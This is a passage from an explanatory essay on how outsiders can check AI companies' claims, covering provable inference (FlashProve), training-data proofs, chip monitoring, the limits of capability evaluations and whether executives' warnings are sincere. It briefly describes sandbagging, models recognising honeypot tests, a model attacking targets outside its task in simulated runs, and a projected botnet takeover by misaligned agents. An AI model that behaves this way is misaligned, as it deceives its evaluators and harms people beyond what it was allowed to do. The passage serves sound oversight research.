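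4. The evaluator checks the proofs, marks the answers and publishes the score beside the fingerprint.
5. Months later, a customer puts a question to the released product, asks for a proof and checks it against the same fingerprint.

The last check fails if the company has switched models in the meantime. The evaluator never sees the weights. Unless the test takes place in an enclave, the company sees the questions, so the evaluator would need new ones next time.

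The fingerprint covers only the weights. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are separate programs, so the unfiltered models that its contractors used could have passed all of these checks. To rule this out, the company would have to fingerprint the filters too and prove that they had run on each exchange.

The protocol also can't improve a bad test. If weak elicitation produces a misleadingly low score, a proof only confirms that the test produced that score.

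### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that can carry out this protocol's proving steps. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at two universities, EPFL and MIT, and at the cryptography company StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports FlashProve's performance on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters (individual weights).

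| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Preparing the fingerprint | 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens (words or parts of words) a second on one Nvidia H100 chip |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking one proof | 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| Extra work for the company | 72 to 94 times the chip time of running the model normally |

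At those rates, one H100 would take about 2.6 hours to produce proofs for a test of 1,000 such requests. The proofs would take up about 19 GB, and the evaluator could check them in under five hours.

FlashProve is much faster than earlier systems. Anthropic says one of them, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, which FlashProve can do in about nine seconds, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Much of the speed comes from Maverick's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only about 17 billion of the model's parameters for each token, and FlashProve does work only for those. Attestable, a start-up, reports 53 to 77 tokens a second with a different model but hasn't published its code. Its system can handle 16,000 tokens at a time, and the company describes its results as early, or alpha-stage,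 according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

Proving every reply would still be prohibitively expensive, but an auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample. If a company secretly answered 1% of requests with a cheaper model, a sample of 500 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Proving one request in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the company's chip time. FlashProve suits this approach because it can prove requests in batches afterwards (Razzaq, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, 2026). The company would have to commit to its log of replies before learning which ones the auditor had picked.

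FlashProve's restrictions are a bigger obstacle than its cost. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain, let alone the long tasks that worry evaluators most. It works only on mixture-of-experts models and hides their weights but not their architecture. Anthropic lists architecture among the details it may redact from METR's reports, so it probably would not want to use FlashProve in its current form on its own models.

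An honest provider could also fail the strictest check. FlashProve proves what a version of the model would write if it used whole-number arithmetic and always chose the most likely next token. Commercial services normally use decimal arithmetic and often choose among likely tokens at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated with the usual arithmetic matched the whole-number model at every token. A looser version of the check tolerates some mismatches, but passing it doesn't establish how the provider generated the text.

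Customers also need to get the fingerprint from someone other than the provider, such as the evaluator who tested the model. Otherwise a provider could publish a cheap model's fingerprint under an expensive model's name and then produce valid proofs. Customers also need to check which parts of a reply a proof covers, since it can apply to only selected tokens.

Users also have to trust the software that checks the proofs. Anthropic wrote mathematical proofs of the system's security in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and built a slow checker in the same language. The faster checker people would normally use has no such guarantee, though the two checkers agreed on every test proof. Anthropic warns that the research paper, the Lean version and the working code may not match exactly, so somebody has to compare them by hand. Anthropic's model, Claude, helped to optimise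 the system, which gives outsiders another reason to read the code.

Anthropic has announced no plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services. It has a separate internal prototype that checks whether outputs on its production systems come from a specific set of weights. In October, Anthropic said it now signs all its internal token traffic, which has already exposed one harmless fault. Signing helps a company notice when an intruder tampers with its models' output, but it does much less for outsiders who doubt the company itself, because the company holds the keys.

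PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as also hoping that such proofs could join a "toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements". If governments limited training, a company could try to show that it was using its chips to answer customers instead. But a proof that a model wrote a reply doesn't identify the chips that produced it, or rule out training at a second data centre.

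### Proving what a model learned from

A regulator might also want to know whether a company trained a model on, say, instructions for hacking. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a procedure that could settle this, called a proof-of-training-data. In the paper's version, the company gives a verifier a transcript of the training run, which contains the data in order, the code, the settings, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

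The verifier can repeat the training between two checkpoints and see whether the result roughly matches the second checkpoint. Repeating every segment would take as much computing as the original run, but a small sample can miss faked segments. If a company had faked 5 of 100 segments, a verifier who repeated 10 at random would have only a 42% chance of picking at least one of the fakes.

Choi and colleagues therefore add a test that needs less computation and can cover every segment. They found that a language model's memorization of a text is strongest just after training on it, so the verifier can check whether each checkpoint shows a jump in memorization of the text that supposedly came just before it. The verifier compares these jumps with those for text the model was never trained on.

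The comparison also limits how much of the claimed data the company could have skipped. If only 3% of the claimed training texts have jumps as small as the smallest 10% among unseen texts, the company can have skipped at most about 30% of the claimed texts (3 ÷ 10). About 10% of any skipped texts would have jumps that small, so skipping more would raise the share above 3%.

A dishonest company might instead look for harmless-looking data that would lead to the same final weights, for example by choosing convenient starting weights or inventing examples that push the weights toward the final ones. To make this harder, the company has to commit in advance to a random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data.

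These checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training, but they aren't mathematically guaranteed to work, and they will almost certainly miss a lie about a few documents. The published tests used small models, though the memory effect was clearer in a model with a billion parameters than in one with 70 million. The most serious limit is that the verifier has to see the training data and the weights, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues left the problem of keeping them confidential to later work.

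### Records on the chips

A truthful transcript of one training run doesn't help if the company hides another. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes detecting hidden runs by monitoring the chips. At random times, each chip would save a fingerprint of whatever part of the model was in its memory. The company would have to supply a training transcript that accounts for every fingerprint. Inspectors would visit randomly chosen chips, read the saved fingerprints and look for tampering. Governments would track chips from the factory to know how many each company owned.

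The largest runs are the easiest to catch because they use so many chips. Shavit considers a projected run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ calculations. To finish it in 30 days, a company with 100,000 H100s would need about 49,000 of them. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips used for the run will have saved at least one within the month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 0.49 × 0.95 ≈ 47% chance of holding evidence of the run, and inspecting five chips would find evidence about 96% of the time. Checking monthly would take 60 inspections a year, compared with about 24,000 to catch a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

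Shavit's design has several gaps:

- By 2023, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of them without the necessary security features and some of them impossible to locate.
- Chips also run other work, such as climate models, and it is hard to tell automatically which records inspectors need.
- A determined owner could tamper with a chip. Shavit expects most such attacks to leave physical damage that inspectors could find.
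- Inspectors couldn't stop anyone from copying the weights of a finished model.

Researchers have since looked for methods that rely less on the chips' own records. Power meters can show roughly what a data centre is doing, and this limited detail may suit rival countries because it reveals fewer secrets. Mauricio Baker of RAND has proposed making chips prove what is in their memory, or that they have erased it. A chip whose memory is full of data chosen by an inspector has no room for a hidden model. Others are trying to extend zero-knowledge proofs to cover how much computing power a training run used. In May 2026, *AViD Workshop 2026* still listed evidence about training as a direction for future research and noted that many of the methods weren't ready for large-scale use.

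### Checking a 20% pledge

In 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of its computing power on making AI safe. A promise like this shows how much cryptographic and hardware checks could verify. A company with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year (100,000 chips × 8,760 hours), so it would have to spend 175.2 million of them on safety, equivalent to running 20,000 chips all year. To prove that it had kept the promise, the company would have to establish four things.

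| Claim | Possible evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| It has 100,000 chips | Sales records, serial numbers, random inspections | Rented or resold chips |
| It has no others | Tracking of chips from the factory | Chips sold before tracking began |
| What ran on them | Fingerprints on the chips, training transcripts, power readings | Tampering, and work that nobody can classify |
| That this work was safety research | People who read the projects and judge them | Reasonable people disagree |

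Hidden chips make the company look more generous than it is. If it had another 20,000 undeclared chips, its real total would be 1,051.2 million chip-hours, and 175.2 million would be only 16.7% of that.

Chip-hours can also mislead when chips differ in speed. If the company gave its safety teams its 20,000 oldest chips, and these were half as fast as the other 80,000, the teams would get 20% of the chip-hours but only 11% of the computing power. The pledge would have to specify a unit that accounts for chip speed.

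If inspectors could reliably identify what each chip was doing at a given time, they could use a random sample of 1,000 chip-hours to estimate the share spent on safety to within about 2.5 percentage points. But they would still have to decide which work counts as safety, and more cryptography wouldn't settle that. Suppose inspectors establish that 90 million chip-hours went to research that everyone considers safety work, and another 100 million to training on human feedback, which makes models both safer and more useful. The company spent 21.7% on safety and kept its promise if the feedback training counts, but spent only 10.3% and broke it if not.

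### Why a proof can't cover an intention

All of this evidence would concern the past year. A company could try to prove its plans for the next year by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of a document that describes them, then releasing the document later. Anyone could then confirm that the document existed when the fingerprint was published. But the company could have published fingerprints of two opposite plans and released only the one that made it look good. A public register that accepted one plan per company would prevent this, but managers could still register a plan they don't intend to follow, or intend to follow it and later change their minds.

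Hardware can come closer to verifying a company's intentions by limiting what the company can do. Shavit suggests that a chip might run code only after a trusted outside server approves it, which would help inspectors find a model's weights in the chip's memory. The same mechanism could in principle enforce a promise to pause training, because the outside body running the server could refuse to approve more. Outsiders would then depend less on the company's sincerity, but they would need to know that it had no chips outside the arrangement and couldn't cancel it when a rival caught up.

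## Judging from outside whether a system could endanger humanity

A company's intentions matter most when its systems could do irreversible harm. Researchers call this existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. To judge whether a particular system adds to this risk, an outsider has to work out whether it could cause or enable such a catastrophe, either by itself or through more powerful systems it helps to build. The outsider also has to work out how soon that could happen and what people outside the company would notice beforehand.

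Many serious dangers fall short of this standard. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Losing $500 billion would be a disaster, but people could probably recover from it, since it is less than 1% of what the world produces in a year. Amodei expected the possible damage to keep growing if AI became more powerful without better safeguards, and the danger would become existential only at that later stage.

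A model can also add to the danger without being able to do much harm itself. If it halves the time its developer needs to build a dangerous model, everyone else has half as long to prepare. A test of the first model's skill at hacking or biology would not detect this.

### Floors and ceilings

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that current evaluation methods can establish only lower bounds on a model's abilities. If a model succeeds at a task, it has the ability, but if it fails, testers have no principled way to tell whether they got its best performance.

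Their main example is the Meta cybersecurity test, on which better elicitation raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 100%. The model scored 71% on its first attempt with better tools, so most of the gain came from the tools rather than from repeated attempts.

The lower bound also applies only to tasks like those in the test. A model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer about 60% of similar ones, but a real target may be harder than the test, or may have an easy weakness that the testers never thought of.

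If testers look for a dangerous ability in a model and don't find it, that is some evidence that the model is safe. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has the ability. If testers would find it half the time when it exists, a search that finds nothing should lower that estimate to about 18%. If they would find it 95% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 2%. But nobody knows how often testers would find a dangerous ability when a model has one.

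In practice, people can put an upper limit on what a weak model can do. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, could barely write a coherent paragraph, and nobody worries that it has a hidden ability to design a weapon. That confidence comes from its many failures at easy tasks and from years of attempts to draw out more ability. The argument weakens as models improve, because a model that can partly do each step of a dangerous task might learn the rest while working on it.

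Barnett and Thiergart think tests are more useful for judging misuse than for judging what a model might do on its own. To assess misuse, testers only have to draw out more of the model's abilities than an attacker could. They may have an advantage, since a company can give them a version without safeguards and let them train it further. That advantage is probably large against amateurs and small against a hostile state, and it mostly disappears if someone steals the model's weights.

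A misaligned model acting on its own might use abilities that no tester had found. It might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Extra training can sometimes force a model to show what it can do, but only if people have examples of the skill to train it on, and they have none for a kind of attack that no human has invented.

Tests of a model's aims have a similar limit. In a honeypot test, researchers give a model an apparent chance to do harm unseen. If the model takes the chance, they learn something important, but if it doesn't, it may be well behaved or it may have recognised the test.

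Companies also use tests to predict when dangerous abilities will arrive. They look for an easier ability that should appear first, and hope that the gap leaves enough time to prepare. Suppose a dangerous ability would arrive nine months after the easier one. A company that tests every six months would detect the easier ability before the dangerous one arrived. If progress became twice as fast, the gap would shrink to four and a half months, and both abilities could appear between two tests. They could also arrive together, since one improvement in training may produce both.

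Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of AI smarter than people, so they have a position to defend. Their paper is from 2024, and testers have improved since. But the asymmetry doesn't depend on their politics or on that year's models. An outsider can use tests to identify the latest point at which someone should act, but a low score doesn't justify waiting.

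### Ranking the evidence

Tests are only one kind of evidence, and nearly all evidence about frontier models depends on their developers to some extent. The table starts with the kinds that depend least on developers.

| Evidence | What outsiders still need from the company | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests of released models | A product that they can use | Minimum ability, and the trend over time |
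| Outside tests before release | Early access, and often a version without safeguards | Minimum ability with fewer obstacles |
| Incidents | Logs, unless a victim notices first | What models do outside tests |
| Spending, hiring and revenue | Accounts and contracts, which others can partly confirm | What the company and its backers expect |
| Insiders' testimony | Staff who are free to speak | Concerns about systems that outsiders can't see |
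| Company statements | Nearly everything | What the company wants people to believe, and sometimes what it knows |

Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes the original Capabilities Index, which compares models that took different tests. METR's time horizon uses a different common scale, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks and timed people on them. The tasks range from software jobs that take a person a few seconds to research problems on which experts need up to eight hours to make progress.

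METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. In January 2026 it added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and reported a faster trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the new rate at about ten times a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. It forecast that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer raise spending on reinforcement learning so quickly.

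Both rates describe success on METR's tasks, not progress towards replacing people. A model with a time horizon of eight hours fails half of the eight-hour tasks, and real jobs also involve colleagues, changing instructions and unwritten goals. When the first results came out, many readers nonetheless took them to mean that AI would be able to do most office jobs within five years.

The best-known independent measurement has also become least precise for the most capable models, which matter most. METR said in May 2026 that its estimates were unreliable above 16 hours with its current tasks. If a model can do nearly all of those tasks, METR can't tell whether the model's true horizon is 20 hours or 200.

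The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gets access to some models before release. The Next Web reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs in the institute's simulated tests with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters off, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute doesn't share OpenAI's commercial interest in the result, but it needed OpenAI to provide the model early and switch off the filters.

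**Incidents** show what models do when nobody has designed the situation as a test. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* describes a Washington Post report that militants in northern Yemen used Claude's coding tools while writing guidance software for rockets. Claude blocked many of their requests but answered some. When a test rocket failed, the militants asked Claude why, but they never got a working weapon. The incident shows that hostile people can get at least this much help despite the safeguards. It is weak evidence about existential risk, because even a working guided rocket wouldn't threaten humanity.

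**Spending and revenue** are harder to fake than words, but they measure expectations and sales more than danger. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. This acceleration could happen without any company growing faster than before. Todd points out that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's ten times, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises.

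Suppose one company has revenue of $10 billion that grows 3.5-fold each year, and another has revenue of $1 billion that grows 10-fold each year. Their combined revenue grows about 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

Investment can mislead in a similar way. Anthropic raised $26 billion in a private share sale alongside its public offering, and the buyers included AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Korea Times. These firms know the industry well, so their decision to invest is worth noticing. But several sell chips or computing power to AI companies, so they may profit from Anthropic's spending even if its models disappoint.

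Insiders at AI companies can see what outsiders can't, though many own shares and those who speak up may not be typical. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that people shouldn't have been surprised when METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up. Insiders had already been saying so in public, and METR's data mostly matched their claims. Readers who dismissed them as salespeople would have been wrong, at least on this question.

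Evidence from the bottom of the table is still worth considering, because the least independent sources often know the most. A company's claim that it has a much stronger unreleased model is weak evidence until someone checks it, but it helps outsiders decide what to ask about.

### Models that outsiders can't test

Public tests cover only released models, so they can lag behind the systems a company is using. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the company's acceleration at 1.5 times or more about six weeks before METR published its estimate of 1.9 times. Without the internal models, someone could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos.

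Epoch's public index gives some support to that argument. In its data to September 2026, the best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, close to the 15 points a year Epoch had estimated from data to December 2025. Anthropic's recent acceleration is hard to see in these figures, but they measure the best model from any company, so one developer could speed up for some time before it changed the overall trend.

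If a company always releases its models four months after finishing them, outsiders see its progress speed up by the same amount, but four months late. They are more likely to be misled when the delay grows. Suppose a company's best internal score rises by 19 points over a year, while its release delay grows from two months to six. The public then sees only eight months of that progress, or about 13 points. If the old rate was 10 points a year, outsiders would think progress was 1.3 times as fast as before, when it was 1.9 times as fast.

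A slowdown in releases could therefore make the problem worse. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that when Amodei called for a slower pace, Elon Musk replied that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from some kinds of misuse, but it would not reduce the risks of using a model inside the company, and independent measurements would fall further behind.

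Companies can also get more out of a publicly available model than outsiders can. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies use their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. Even if that figure is far too high, an outsider testing a model on a small budget may greatly underestimate what the developer can achieve with it.

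The same gap makes companies harder to compare. METR's lower estimate for all developers presumably left out other companies' unreleased models, so outsiders would need similar access at OpenAI and Google to know whether Anthropic was unusual.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Much of what outsiders hear about unreleased models comes from executives who warn that AI is dangerous. Some critics treat these warnings as advertising. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among interpretations of Amodei's September essay. He also quotes China's state-run *Global Times*, which saw the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI with technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies". Quartz was milder about Amodei's earlier essay, from January, which it thought also worked as a "positioning statement".

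Others think the warnings deserve weight because they come from someone who knows the technology and could make money by staying quiet. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Saanya Ojha rejected the charge that Amodei stokes fear to protect his market position. She thought he genuinely felt obliged to describe what he expected. Alberto also took the September essay at face value, partly because readers can find weaknesses in the proposal without doubting its author's motives.

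Both theories make predictions about what Amodei and Anthropic should do.

| Question | If the warnings are mainly commercial | If they are mainly sincere | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did they begin? | When there was something to sell | Possibly much earlier | Amodei worked on AI risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed |
| When do they get stronger? | Near fundraising | After incidents or sudden progress | The incidents and the flotation were months apart |
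| Whom would the proposed rules burden? | Mostly rivals | Anthropic as well | Nobody can tell without the text of a law |
| What does Anthropic do alone? | Cheap gestures | Some expensive steps | It let in outside evaluators and announced other voluntary steps |

The first row counts against the simplest version of the marketing theory. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on how AI systems can go wrong, before his company existed, so he can't have written it to sell the company's shares. But the theory could still explain why he warns so prominently now, or why he prefers certain remedies.

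The timing of the essay doesn't settle this. He published it in September, when the flotation was two months away, but he was also responding to OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face and to faster progress since the summer. His January warning that superhuman AI could do civilisation-level damage (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)) came before those incidents, but a link with the flotation can't be ruled out there either, because finanzen.ch's *Anthropic-Aktie voraus?* (2025) had reported a month earlier that Anthropic had hired a law firm to prepare a listing. Anthropic has also raised private money repeatedly, so almost any warning would fall near an attempt to attract investors.

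The claim that Amodei warned against his own commercial interest is weaker than it first appears. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If so, proposing it did little to harm that interest. A slowdown could even help the leading companies stay ahead, and Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI had pulled so far ahead that the others would struggle to catch up.

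Other companies' reactions only partly fit this theory. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells more chips when AI companies race, opposed the slowdown. But The Indian Express notes that Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported it along with OpenAI, and a company that is behind has less reason to preserve the current ranking. Their support may also mean little, since they gave up nothing by announcing it.

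Warnings have commercial costs for Anthropic because they can encourage strict rules and public opposition to the data centres it needs. Hostility to data centres arguably helped the Democrats in the 2026 midterm elections, according to The Korea Times. Amodei had complained in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that political institutions were moving much too slowly for AI. Outlook India describes the essay as a case for letting governments intervene when a company deploys a very risky system. That power could delay Anthropic's own products, but Anthropic might accept the delay if it expected to comply more easily than its rivals.

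The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* mentions that Amodei also supports limits on sales of advanced chips to China. The *Global Times* can describe this as protection from competitors, but someone who sincerely feared that a slowdown would let an authoritarian government take the lead would ask for the same limits.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company attracts good staff and customers and so pushes its rivals to become more careful. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose Anthropic. If the strategy works, even sincere warnings and precautions are good for business, so it is hard to separate concern about safety from commercial interest.

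Amodei's message is convenient for an AI company to believe. He says that the dangers are serious, that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, and that careful developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that he asserts this optimism without really arguing for it. Amodei may be sincere, but running an AI company may also make it easier for him to believe that the world needs a careful one. He does say that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

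Better evidence would come from cases where safety and profit clearly conflict. In November Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI may improve itself, and set rules on the overall pace of development. If Congress drafts such a law, outsiders can see whether Anthropic supports the clauses that would cost it most. They can also see whether Amodei keeps giving his warnings after the founders have sold many of their shares, and whether Anthropic holds back a valuable model while a rival releases a similar one.

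For now, readers can often avoid the question of motive by checking the claim itself. Amodei's statement that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer turned out roughly right for his own company, whatever his reasons for making it. His botnet forecast is harder to check. It covers March to September 2027, and if no such attack happens, he could reply that models had the ability but didn't use it, or that better safeguards stopped them.

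### Checking one claim

The claim that AI is now speeding up AI development is a good test of how much an outsider can verify. It first needs to be more precise, because it could mean that programmers write code faster, that a whole company makes progress faster, or that AI systems improve themselves without people. METR measured company-wide progress at Anthropic, as progress on well-specified tasks. ETV Bharat quotes METR's view that AI can't yet contribute in major ways, on its own, to the most important parts of training a model.

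Next, the outsider should ask who gains if people believe the claim. Anthropic does, because investors like rapid progress and a sense of urgency helps Amodei's proposals. OpenAI does too, since it has told the public it is making good progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People who want strict AI rules also benefit. But companies can also gain by playing it down. In its public risk report of 14 August, Anthropic wrote that its research was "not yet" twice as fast, and a higher figure would have brought it closer to its own danger threshold. Four weeks later, in an essay that asked the industry to slow down, Amodei wrote that AI was advancing "drastically faster".

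The two statements are compatible, because a pace just under twice the old one is still drastically faster. But each wording suited its purpose, and readers who saw only one would have got a different impression from those who saw only the other. Anthropic probably wasn't simply exaggerating, since METR criticized the August report for understating the speed-up.

Very little of the evidence is fully independent. Anyone can test the released models, and those tests show rapid progress but only a weak sign of recent acceleration. METR's assessment and Thomas Kwa's estimate both started from figures that Anthropic supplied or published. Revenue growth is consistent with the claim but could have other causes.

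The outsider then needs to know what the company withheld, which in this case was most of METR's best evidence. Mowshowitz infers that the withheld evidence makes a stronger case than the public report. That is plausible, because METR had seen all of it when it reached its conclusions. But much of that evidence was ambiguous, so the redactions aren't further proof of acceleration.

Several kinds of new evidence would change the estimate:

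- An outsider could retest Anthropic's older models with today's tools. If their scores rose, past progress was faster than it seemed and the acceleration was smaller.
- A trial could randomly assign real research projects to be done with or without the newest internal model. A small difference in speed would count against AI as the main cause.
- METR could repeat the assessment at OpenAI or Google. Similar results there would make an error in Anthropic's data a less likely explanation.
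- Tests on messy work, where nobody can grade the answer automatically, could show whether the faster progress extends beyond well-specified tasks.
- Anthropic's next public models could score no higher than the old trend predicted, which would suggest that the internal scores had been misleading.

On present evidence, AI is very likely helping Anthropic develop models faster. A doubling of the overall pace is a reasonable central guess, though METR gave a wide range. AI's share of the increase is much less certain. Nobody has published comparable evidence about the other companies.

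The future pace of progress is even more uncertain. If it stays at twice the old rate, the next two years will bring what would have been four years of progress at the old rate. If it falls to 1.3 times, they will bring 2.6 years' worth. If it stays at twice for one year and doubles again in the second, they will bring six years' worth.

These figures aren't enough to predict when AI could become an existential danger. That would also require knowing how much further models must improve before one could cause an irreversible catastrophe, and whether safeguards would improve as quickly. Benchmark scores don't measure either. The acceleration still matters because, however much improvement remains, it would give companies and governments less time to notice a warning sign and act on it.
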